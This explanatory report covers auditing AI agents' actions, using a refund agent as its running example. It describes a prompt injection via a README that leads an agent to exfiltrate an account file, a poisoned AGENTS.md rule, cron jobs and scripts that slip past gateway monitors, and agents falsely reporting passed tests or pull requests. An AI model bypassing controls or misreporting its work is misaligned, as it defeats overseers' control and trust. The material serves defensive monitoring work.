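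The kernel's record of the $180 refund contains a program name, a time and a network address, but not the order, the amount or the chat, because the script encrypts its request before passing it to the kernel. The record of the $60 refund is even less useful, because it shows the harness connecting to the gateway and everything afterwards happens on other machines. Wong and Chen describe the same limit for remote tools, where local tracing can show the call but not what the tool did with it.

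The method of collection also affects which processes are recorded. ExecWeave's portable collector takes snapshots of running processes at fixed intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two of them. Wong and Chen measured this with 30 trials at each setting. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, the collector found 13 of 30 processes that lasted about 260 milliseconds and none of those that lasted about 16 milliseconds. Even with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it found only 18 of the 30 shortest processes. A script that issues one refund could finish between snapshots, so its absence from the log is weak evidence that it didn't run.

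A gap in the record can also lead to a false accusation. ExecWeave links a command in the agent's log to a process if exactly one compatible process appears within a short period, and makes no link if it finds several. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one. On a shared machine, an auditor might blame the agent for a script that an employee ran.

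Snapshots also added a median of 62% to 409% to the running time of three workloads that made heavy use of files and processes. The highest figure comes from a job that took only 0.09 seconds without the collector, so starting and stopping the collector probably accounts for much of it.

### How AgentSight links model output to system activity

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the gaps between snapshots and the missing purpose. The system uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Before loading a program, the kernel verifies that it will finish and use memory safely. The operator attaches the program to an event, and the kernel runs it each time that event occurs. The agent's code doesn't have to change.

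AgentSight works in four steps:

1. **It captures the agent's exchanges with the model.** These travel over an encrypted connection, so a recorder on the network would collect unreadable data. AgentSight instead attaches probes to two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. A program calls SSL_write to send data and SSL_read to receive it. The probes copy the text before SSL_write encrypts it and after SSL_read decrypts it.
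2. **It records system activity.** Other probes run when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel keeps events from the agent's process and its descendants and discards the rest.
3. **It links the two streams.** AgentSight checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response matches one in the system call.
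4. **It passes the linked trace to a second language model**, which looks for suspicious behavior and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

For the $180 refund, the trace could contain the model's request to run a script, the new process and its connection to the payment service. It would include the amount only if the probes also captured the script's own encrypted traffic.

Closeness in time and matching text make a causal link likely but don't prove it. If one agent process handles two chats at once, both may have received a model response just before the connection, so timing wouldn't show which chat caused it. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the three signals in the third step definitively establish causal relationships.

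Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without it. With AgentSight, understanding a code repository took 132.33 seconds instead of 127.98 (3.4% longer), writing code took 23.64 instead of 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling a repository took 92.72 instead of 92.40 (0.4%), an average increase of 2.9%. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's response time could explain much of the increase. The figures can't be compared directly with ExecWeave's, which come from local file work without a model.

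The most relevant of the three case studies is an attack. Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a project whose README directed it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent read a file that lists the machine's user accounts and sent the file to an outside server, in a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the sequence a likely attack. The other two cases concern efficiency. One agent kept repeating a failed web search, and six coding agents delayed each other by locking shared files.

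The attack shows that the trace can contain the evidence a reviewer needs. But one attack isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model flagged harmless builds.

### How AgentLoupe traces delayed actions

The retailer's agent could also write its refund script in the afternoon and use cron, the system's scheduler, to run it at night. The script's process would then descend from cron rather than the agent and start hours after the model's response, so AgentSight's filter would discard it.

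*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to follow such cases. It also captures the model's traffic at the encryption library. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, an eBPF program numbers that exchange and attaches the number as a label to the thread that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the label. When a labeled process writes a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network sockets carry labels in a similar way. At night, the refund script would get its label from the file, and the label on its connection to the payment service would identify the afternoon's exchange.

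Labels that spread this freely could end up on almost every process. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label at each independent prompt and records a link to the old one instead of merging them. It also prevents a label from replacing a newer one or one from another session, and logs each blocked replacement as a link.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two delayed attacks. In the first, the agent installed an hourly job that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker's address. AgentLoupe's log of 165 entries linked the job to the model exchange that had produced its script. In the second, one session added a malicious rule to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, and a later session read the file and ran the command in it. A log of 126 entries linked the two sessions through the file.

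The extra tracking takes time. This table gives the average increase in running time over five runs of each task:

| Task | Time without a recorder | AgentSight | AgentLoupe with label spreading off | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 167.14 s | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 100.40 s | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compile source code | 23.00 s | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

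A recorder can't make compilation faster, so the negative figure is a sign of random variation between runs. The overhead of spreading labels during compilation looks too large to be random variation.

Bao and colleagues compare the two systems' detection less directly. They ran AgentSight to measure its overhead, but they infer from its design that it would miss the links in both attacks. They leave a comparison in the same environment to future work. The inference is sound for the scheduled job, which falls outside both the process tree and the time window.

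Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe's labels create false links or miss real ones. Shared files are one likely source of error. If a label applies to a whole file, a process that reads one customer's entry could pick up the label of a chat about another customer. A tester should check a label against the file's contents before relying on it.

### At the target service

The payment service carries out and records both the $60 refund and the $180 refund, because the script also has to use this service to move the money. Its ledger can show the amount, the time and whether the money reached the card, which may happen days after the service returns a success code. It can also show requests the service itself refused, such as an attempt to refund the same payment twice.

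The ledger contains none of the gateway's denials, because blocked requests never reach it. It also lacks the chat, the model's request and the policy version. If all the retailer's software shares one payment key, the ledger may not show whether the agent or an employee issued a refund.

The agent has no ordinary way to edit an outside provider's ledger, although a valid key would let it add transactions. Using the existing ledger takes little work, but the provider decides which fields it contains and how long to keep them. An internal service needs more care because an agent with broad rights over the retailer's order database might be able to change both the orders and their audit log.

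The table compares the four places, assuming that the control runs in the gateway.

| | Harness | Gateway | Operating system | Target service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Yes, with the conversation | Yes, if the call goes through it | Only as a process, file access or connection | Only if the request arrives |
| Decision | Only if the gateway reports it | Yes | No | Its own refusals only |
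| Completion | As reported by the tool | As reported by the tool | For local actions | Yes |
| Effect | No | No | Local changes | Yes |
| The $180 refund | A script ran | Nothing | A script contacted the payment service | A $180 refund |
| Could the agent alter the record? | Often, if its scripts share the harness's account | Not without access to the gateway | With administrator rights | Not usually, if an outside company runs the service |
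| Main cost | Updates and protection of chats | Routing all tools and keeping the gateway running | Slower programs and large logs | Dependence on the provider's fields and retention |

### Recording effects before they become permanent

None of these records normally shows what a denied action would have done, so a reviewer has to judge from the request alone whether the control prevented harm or wrongly denied the action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for shell commands by running each command first and then deciding whether to keep the result.

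The Caper system runs a coding agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command with network access turned off. It traces the command's system calls and withholds the output from the agent. A program condenses the trace into a report of the command's effects, and a separate language model compares the report with the user's task. If this model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

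The report lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored credentials. For output and connections, it also lists the files the same process had read beforehand. On one benchmark, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace. In one case, the agent ran a script whose name suggested a routine check of the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to connect to three outside addresses, and the approver blocked it.

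Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent causes harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks with Caper, 19.7% without an approval step, and 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and blocking the harmless version counted as a false deny.

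| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it left the approver as suspicious of the harmless twins as before. Observing the effects let the approver tell the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. Each system ran each task only once, and no task included an attacker who tried to deceive Caper, for instance with a tool that behaves well when it detects a sandbox.

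The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver's own decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

Caper can't take back a refund, because restoring a snapshot only restores the container's files. The retailer could get part of the benefit by entering each refund in its own database as "pending" and recalculating the order's total. The gateway would check that total before it sent anything to the payment service. If the gateway denied the refund, the log would still show the total the order would have reached. The log should mark that total as expected rather than actual.

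### Declared and observed tool behavior

Harness and gateway logs identify an action by the tool's name. The tool's developer chose that name and wrote the description that the model uses to select the tool, but the code may not match either one. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query as an analytics event. A harness or gateway log would show only a weather lookup.

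To find out how common such mismatches are, Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A program gathered the code behind each tool, and a language model compared it with the tool's description. Of the 17,030 tools that could be compared, 1,907 didn't match their descriptions, which is 9.93% of all 19,200. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

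Many of these mismatches matter little for authorization. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a tool doing less than described. But 24.8% were undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the language model's verdicts by hand. Of the 200 mismatches it had reported, 8 were wrong, and it had missed 5 mismatches among the 200 tools it had passed. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true number of mismatches is closer to 2,200, though this estimate is uncertain because it relies on only five missed cases.

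In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) examined which evidence exposes a malicious tool. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones derived from real tools, with the descriptions unchanged. One malicious document converter, for example, converted documents but also sent them to an outside address. The researchers used fixed rules to decide whether to reject each tool, with more evidence available at each stage.

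| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects observed in a test run | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules judged half the tools correctly, no better than chance. When they also had system calls, they no longer rejected any harmless tools outright, but they still restricted all eight. Source code helped them catch one more malicious tool, but it also counted against legitimate administrative tools, which need powerful functions.

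With 16 tools, one changed verdict moves accuracy by more than six percentage points. Test runs also reveal only the behavior they trigger. A tool that misbehaves only for refunds over $500 would pass a test with a $60 refund.

The retailer can apply the same comparison to its refund tool. Before deployment, it runs the tool against a simulated payment service and checks that each call produces exactly one refund, for the right order and amount. It saves the results with the tool's version number and repeats the test after every update. In production, the completion record should include the version number, and the effect record should come from the payment service rather than the tool's success message.

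### Choosing two recorders for the refund agent

Two recorders can cover all four events if the retailer places them well.

1. **List every way to issue a refund.** The list includes the refund tool, scripts, scheduled jobs and any employee software that uses the same payment account. It also includes routes that the retailer believes it has blocked.
2. **Record where all these routes meet.** For refunds, this is the payment provider's ledger. For the agent's emails, it would be the mail server.
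3. **Record where the control decides.** The gateway's log supplies the attempts and denials that the ledger lacks. A harness log would be a poor substitute, because it may not contain the decision and the agent may be able to alter it.
4. **Fill in the missing fields.** The harness attaches the chat, customer and agent version to each call, using the login session rather than the model's text. The gateway sends its call identifier to the payment provider as a reference number, and uses a payment key that no other software has.
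5. **Check that the two recorders can fail separately.** They should not share a machine, an administrator account or a storage location. A ledger copy that the gateway produces doesn't count as a second record.
6. **Test the pair with known actions.** In the payment provider's test environment, the retailer issues the refunds below and compares each log with the expected entries.

| Test | Expected in the gateway's log | Expected in the ledger |
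|---|---|---|
| $60 refund through the tool | Attempt, "allow" and completion | $60 refund with the same call identifier |
| $180 refund without approval | Attempt and "deny" | Nothing |
| $60 refund that times out | Attempt, "allow" and outcome "unknown" | A $60 refund or nothing |
| $180 refund by script | Nothing | $180 refund without a call identifier from the gateway |

The last test requires a script with a valid test key. If the refund appears in the ledger, comparing the ledger with the gateway's log will reveal the bypass. Logging only at the gateway and harness would fail this test, since neither records the refund itself. Combining gateway logs with operating-system tracing would work better, but the tester would see an unexplained connection without the refund amount.

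The pair is enough for an agent that can only look up orders, issue refunds and send email through the gateway. If the agent can also run scripts, the retailer should add operating-system tracing, because the ledger can't identify the program behind a refund or show an attempt that a firewall stopped. If reviewers must judge whether a refund matched the customer's request, they will also need the harness's record of the conversation.

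## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

The retailer should test its two recorders, the gateway's log and the payment provider's ledger, before running its rules on them. If the gateway drops the entry for an unapproved $180 refund, the rules find no violation. A missing approval record makes a proper refund look like a violation.

Financial auditors separately check a record for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record contains every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315. A tester also needs to know whether anyone later changed the entries.

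### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure completeness with two numbers:

coverage = (relevant actions with at least one field on record) / (all relevant actions)

fidelity = the average, over the actions on record, of (required fields on record) / (required fields)

Relevant actions are those that matter to the policy, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents. The required fields are the minimum needed to reconstruct what an action did outside the agent. If a log records every refund the agent issues, but only as "refund tool called", its coverage is 1 and its fidelity is close to 0. If it records only half the refunds but describes those in full, its coverage is 0.5 and its fidelity is 1.

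Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when important data is missing. Suppose each refund has five required fields and the log lacks the amount for 100 of 2,900 refunds. Fidelity is 1 − 100/(5 × 2,900), or 99.3%. But if those 100 are all among the 200 refunds over $100, the tester can't apply the approval rule to half the refunds it covers.

Coverage is harder to measure because the tester can't tell from the log alone how many entries are missing. Counting them requires an outside reference, which Zhao describes as an independent record that every relevant action must reach and that the agent doesn't write.

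An agent's own account of its work is a poor reference for checking a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such accounts with session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that did not appear in its log. These comparisons assume that the session logs were complete.

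Coverage also depends on which actions the operator counts as relevant. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares a log of tool calls with a fuller one that also records when the harness saves memories, shortens the conversation or restores an earlier state. The researchers injected faults into 120 runs and left another 120 clean. The tool-call log exposed 16.7% of the faults and the fuller log 98.3%, with no false alarms from either. An operator who counted only tool calls could therefore report full coverage and miss most of these faults. However, the researchers chose kinds of fault that their recorder was designed to capture, so the 98.3% is weak evidence of how well it would detect faults they didn't anticipate.

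### Reconciling the gateway's log with the ledger

Reconciliation means matching two independent records of the same actions. The retailer uses call identifiers to match a month's completed refunds in the gateway's log with the refunds made under the agent's credential in the payment ledger.

| | In the ledger | Not in the ledger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the gateway's log | 2,890 | 10 | 2,900 |
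| Not in the gateway's log | 30 | Unknown | |
| Total | 2,920 | | |

Measured against the ledger, the gateway's coverage is 2,890/2,920, or 99.0%. The 40 unmatched entries need individual investigation, because each could have several causes.

| Unmatched entries | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in the ledger only | The agent bypassed the gateway | No gateway call identifier in the ledger; a script or connection in the operating system's record |
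| | The gateway's recorder lost the completion | An attempt and a decision with the same identifier |
| | The request timed out but went through | An outcome of "unknown" in the gateway's log |
| | Other software used the agent's credential | Which programs and employees can read the payment key |
| 10 in the gateway's log only | The provider has not posted the refund yet | The next month's ledger |
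| | The tool reported success without a refund | The provider's record of requests |
| | The refund went out under another credential | The rest of the ledger |
| | Someone or something wrote a false entry | Who can write to the log |

The two groups may also overlap. If the payment service dropped a call identifier, the same refund would appear once in each group. At most, all 10 gateway entries pair with ledger entries, which leaves 20 ledger entries unexplained and makes coverage 2,900/2,920, or 99.3%. The tester can look for such pairs by order, amount and time, but these matches are less certain than matches by call identifier, so the tester should report the counts both with and without them.

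Even with 99.0% coverage, the 30 entries in the missing 1% could include every unauthorized refund of the month, because an agent that bypasses the gateway is most likely to do so for refunds that the gateway would deny. The coverage figure also applies only to completed refunds, so it doesn't show whether the gateway lost any records of denials or emails.

The 2,890 matched refunds also need checking, because the two records may show different amounts for the same refund. If one shows $60 and the other shows $180, the gateway recorded the event but got the amount wrong.

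Zhao explains what an operator can claim from such a reconciliation. Suppose the retailer claims that every refund over $100 in March had prior approval. One proven exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the retailer must show that the record captured every refund and that each one complied. If the records show neither an exception nor full compliance, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. Until the retailer has traced the 30 unexplained refunds, perfect compliance among the other 2,890 can't support its claim.

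The approval record needs the same scrutiny. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat, but the policy requires a permission from a separate authorization server. The server's log contains no such permission, which proves a violation only if the log is complete for that period. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the permission existed.

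### Estimating what both recorders missed

Reconciliation can't fill one cell of the table, the number of refunds missing from both records, but capture-recapture can estimate it. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Let N be the true number of refunds. If the gateway records each refund with probability p and the ledger records each with probability q, and the two are independent, then the expected counts are Np in the gateway's log, Nq in the ledger and Npq in both. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the matches leaves N:

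N ≈ (2,900 × 2,920) / 2,890 ≈ 2,930.1

The two records together list 2,890 + 30 + 10 = 2,930 different refunds, so the estimate for refunds missing from both is about 0.1.

That result assumes that every entry stands for a real refund and that the recorders miss refunds independently. If the 10 gateway-only entries are false, the gateway has 2,890 real refunds, all of them in the ledger, and the estimate falls to 2,920. Independence fails when some route bypasses both recorders.

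Suppose the retailer has forgotten an old account with a second payment provider, and a script uses it to issue 70 refunds. None of them reaches the gateway or the first provider's ledger. The true number is now 3,000, but all three figures in the formula stay the same, so the estimate stays at 2,930. Another year of data from the same two recorders wouldn't reveal the missing refunds. The method is useful for accidental losses with unrelated causes. Finding refunds that both records miss requires a fresh list of refund routes or a third record, such as the retailer's bank statement.

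### Testing the recorders while they run

With a monthly reconciliation, the retailer may discover a failure weeks late. It can find many failures sooner by inserting known events. Each hour, a scheduled program requests a $1 refund on a test order through the gateway. After 30 days, the log should contain 720 of these refunds. If the recorder were losing 1% of entries at random, the chance of finding all 720 would be less than 0.1%.

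The test requests should follow the same path as the agent's calls, and the recorder should be unable to treat them differently. Some should be requests that the gateway must deny, because different code may log denials and a missing denial record can't be detected from the payment ledger.

Sequence numbers show which calls are missing from a log. If the harness numbers each call before sending it, and the gateway's log contains calls 1041 and 1043, the tester knows that 1042 is missing. Numbers assigned by the gateway would not reveal a call that never arrived. Numbering also can't reveal calls missing from the end of the log, because a log that stops at 1043 looks complete whether or not the harness sent 1044.

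*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that ends each session with a closing record, which should include the number of entries. If an agent crashes and later resumes, the format requires an error record marking the gap. Sessions without a closing record count as "orphaned", and monitoring software should look for them. The format is an individual's draft for an internet standard, so operators shouldn't assume that their tools follow it.

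A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at regular intervals, such as once a minute, to show that it is running. Without heartbeats, a period with no calls looks the same in the log as a period when the recorder was down. Each heartbeat should include the number of calls received since the previous heartbeat, because a recorder can keep running after it loses its connection to the gateway.

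Clocks need checking because many rules depend on the order of events. Sharif calls for an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. The retailer can also check its clocks with its test refunds. If the gateway sends a request at 14:05:00.0 and gets the response at 14:05:00.8, the payment service must have handled it between those times. A ledger time of 14:05:03.0 means the clocks differ by at least 2.2 seconds.

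The retailer should also stop the recorder in a test environment and then request a $60 refund. If the refund goes through, any real outage will leave actions unrecorded. The gateway could instead hold refunds until it can write to the log, which keeps the record complete but makes customers wait. The retailer should test a full disk and a broken network connection separately, because software may handle them differently.

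Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, included faults of this kind when testing a control for agents that run commands on a Windows computer. The 32 fault cases included an audit log that couldn't accept new entries and a missing policy file. The control correctly refused to act in 87.5% of the fault tests. The measured rate once fell to 81.2% because one of the deliberate faults had silently stopped taking effect after a code change. A tester who stops a recorder should therefore confirm that it has stopped.

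### Completeness and speed under load

A recorder that passes all these checks when traffic is light may still lose entries when it is heavy, and Jing found a large difference between the two conditions. The control wrote its decisions, executions and results to a single file. When the main benchmark ran its 313 cases one after another, the file contained every expected entry for the full versions of the control. Jing could use the benchmark as the outside reference because he knew which requests it had sent.

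The file lost 9.66% of entries when two writers used it at the same time, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The test also left 12 malformed lines, and the software that read the file skipped such lines without warning.

Jing stopped entries from being lost by letting only one writer use the file at a time, writing each entry in a single operation, and waiting for the computer to save it to disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, no entries went missing. Each write took about 4.5 times as long.

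A gateway that handles several chats at once can lose log entries in the same way if each chat writes to a shared file. Real requests coincide less often than they do in a stress test, so fewer entries would probably be lost, but the losses would be concentrated in the busiest hours. An hourly test refund could easily miss them. The retailer should send a known number of requests from several programs at once and count the log entries.

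The file's size also affects how quickly it can be searched. The control searches earlier entries to check, for example, whether an agent has already used an approval. Jing timed these searches in a 50,000-line file before and after changing the software to read backwards from the end.

| Search in a 50,000-line log | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent approval | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
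| Oldest entry | 676 ms | 228 ms |

With 40,000 attempts a month and four records per attempt, the retailer's log would reach 50,000 lines in about nine days. The retailer would need an index or smaller files well before the end of the month. Jing warns that requests to look up very old approvals could still slow the control, giving an attacker a way to obstruct it.

In runs of about 24 hours, response time grew by 50.0 milliseconds for every 10,000 lines before the change and 25.1 milliseconds after it. Part of the remaining growth came from the test program, which read the whole log to find the latest entry. After the test program was fixed, response time grew by 4.6 milliseconds for every 10,000 lines in a six-hour run. All these tests used one computer and one Python program, so the loss rates don't apply to logging services that spread their work over several machines.

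### Four levels of protection against changes

Someone could also edit a complete log after the recorder has written it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change | Anyone with write access can edit an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage system prevents deletion and reordering | No cryptographic link reveals a change by someone who gets around the storage system |
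| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash | Someone who controls the whole log can compute a new chain |
| 3: signed | A private key signs entries or batches, so an outsider can verify them | Whoever controls the key can sign false entries |

A log with separately signed entries would reach level 3, but nobody could tell from the signatures that an entry was missing unless the log also had a chain or a count. A retailer that wants to detect deletions needs both signatures and links between entries.

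*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple chain. The software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, and uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first entry. Here is a chain of three entries for an unapproved refund, with short invented hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
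|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a $180 refund on order 5512 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Gateway allows it, approver "none" | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Payment service refunds $180 | a940 | 3bd2 |

Suppose an employee changes the approver in entry 2 to "Dana". When a program recomputes the hash, it gets e815 instead of a940 and reports the change. If the employee replaces the stored hash with e815 as well, entry 3 still contains a940 as the previous hash, so the program finds a mismatch there. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

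Someone who controls the whole file can do that in a fraction of a second, and the new chain passes the check. Somebody else must hold a copy of the original final hash, 3bd2, to detect the change, because the rewritten log ends in a different hash. The same copy reveals deletions from the end. If the employee removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in a940 instead of 3bd2. The retailer could send its latest hash to an outside accountant every hour. An intruder could then avoid detection only when rewriting entries made since the last hash was sent.

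*VCT* (2026) describes an older method in which Schneier and Kelsey combined a hash chain with a key that changes over time. An intruder who takes over the logging computer doesn't get the earlier keys, so they can't change earlier entries without detection.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish regular fingerprints of the log on a public blockchain. They intend this for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the copies. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so the retailer's 160,000 monthly records would cost about $3.70 a month. In tests with simulated agent activity, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. The mathematics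 is designed to expose these changes, so the result mainly shows that the software applies it correctly.

A chain needs one agreed order of entries. If two writers each link a new entry to the same earlier entry, the chain splits. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by sending all entries through a single writer, while Sharif requires a separate chain for each parallel session.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data from the middle of a chain of log entries. Sharif replaces the deleted entry with a marker, called a tombstone, that keeps the original entry's hash so that a checking program can accept the break. An insider could abuse this by deleting the record of an unauthorized refund and labeling it a privacy deletion, so the tester should match each tombstone to a deletion request.

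### What a chain cannot prove

A valid chain doesn't show that the recorder logged every event. If a script sends a refund straight to the payment service, the gateway's chain stays valid even though the refund is missing from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, because the system protects only the events that reach the recorder. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, signed chains also don't stop an attacker from steering the agent to a route that nobody logs, or from flooding the recorder with events until it drops some.

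A hash chain does not show that its entries are true. If the gateway misreads $180 as $18, the chain will preserve the wrong amount. An intruder who takes over the recorder can write false entries with valid hashes, and with valid signatures if the signing key is on the same machine. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log does not rule out changes made before it was signed.

Zhao treats integrity and completeness as separate conditions. An operator that claims its logs are complete and tamper-proof needs a hash held by another party to check for changes, and an independent record to check for missing events. Even then, the operator can't show that the log is tamper-proof, because a hash chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it.

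### Experiments on current agent software

Nian and colleagues argue that agent software often lacks the basis for a good audit and that better records are practical. They support this with three sets of measurements, each of which uses a tool built by members of their group.

The first is a scan of the source code of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner looks for risky patterns without running the software. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

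These findings don't measure missing log entries. The paper argues that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The 617 findings are also possible faults, not confirmed ones, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence group. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a newer version of the scanner, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its extensions, so the share may be different for the six projects.

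The second set tests the speed of Aegis, the tool-call firewall described earlier, which writes a signed, hash-chained record of each call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

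This is good evidence that signed records need not slow an agent much. But the test ran its calls one after another, so it doesn't show whether Aegis would lose entries when many writers log at once, as Jing's control did. Nian and colleagues also don't compare the Aegis log with an independent record to measure its coverage.

The third set examines what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone, using a method in which each agent in a group slightly adjusts its word choice according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the changes, but an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of the final text. The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens, the small units of text a model produces, to the right agent and recovered much of the order of the agents' passages.

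In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the rate of attribution to the right agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. This is still far too unreliable to assign blame for a refund. The tests also covered shuffled boundaries and redacted text, but not an attacker who deliberately tries to destroy the signal.

The method works only if the operator installed it before the agents wrote the text, and it identifies which agent wrote a text, not which agent made a tool call. It could suggest which agent wrote "your refund is on its way", but it couldn't recover the amount, the approval or the gateway's decision. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't check a policy or repair an altered record. They also say they haven't yet combined the three tools in a full audit of one deployed system.

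## Trying a policy on live traffic before enforcing it

Once the retailer trusts its record, it can test a new rule before the rule affects customers. Suppose it is considering lowering the amount the agent may refund without approval from $100 to $60. The retailer can find out which refunds this would stop in two ways. In log-only evaluation, the control runs the new rule on each live request and records the decision without enforcing it. In a replay, the tester runs the rule on requests already in the log.

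Trying a policy on live traffic before enforcing it is a practice older than AI agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs actions it would have denied but lets them proceed. Websites can also send browsers a report-only security policy. The browser reports content that breaks the policy but still loads it.

### Choosing between log-only evaluation and replay

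Replay is faster. The retailer can try ten limits on the same month of refunds in an afternoon, correct a mistake in the rule and run it again. But a replay can use only stored facts. Suppose a rule bans refunds to accounts less than 30 days old, and the log doesn't contain the account's age. An account that was 20 days old at the time of the refund may be 50 days old when the tester looks it up, so the replay would allow a refund that the rule should have denied.

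A log-only run avoids this problem because the control looks up each fact at the time of the request. It also tests the connections the rule depends on, such as whether the gateway receives the account's age. The drawback is that a month of evidence takes a month to collect.

The retailer can therefore replay several candidates, discard the bad ones and run the best one in log-only mode. If someone is already exploiting a gap in the policy, though, losses will continue during a month of log-only evaluation. In that case, the retailer should enforce the new rule at once and correct any false denies afterwards.

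### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers log-only evaluation in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, which controls agents' tool calls. AWS previewed the service in December 2025 and released it in full on March 3, 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Operators write rules in Cedar, or in plain English that the service converts to Cedar. AWS uses automated reasoning to check the converted rules for any that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

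The rules are in a policy engine, and the operator chooses one mode for the whole engine. In ENFORCE mode, the gateway acts on the engine's decisions. In LOG_ONLY mode, the engine records its decision on every call in the trace, but the gateway lets the call through. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing policies in LOG_ONLY mode first to avoid unintended denials.

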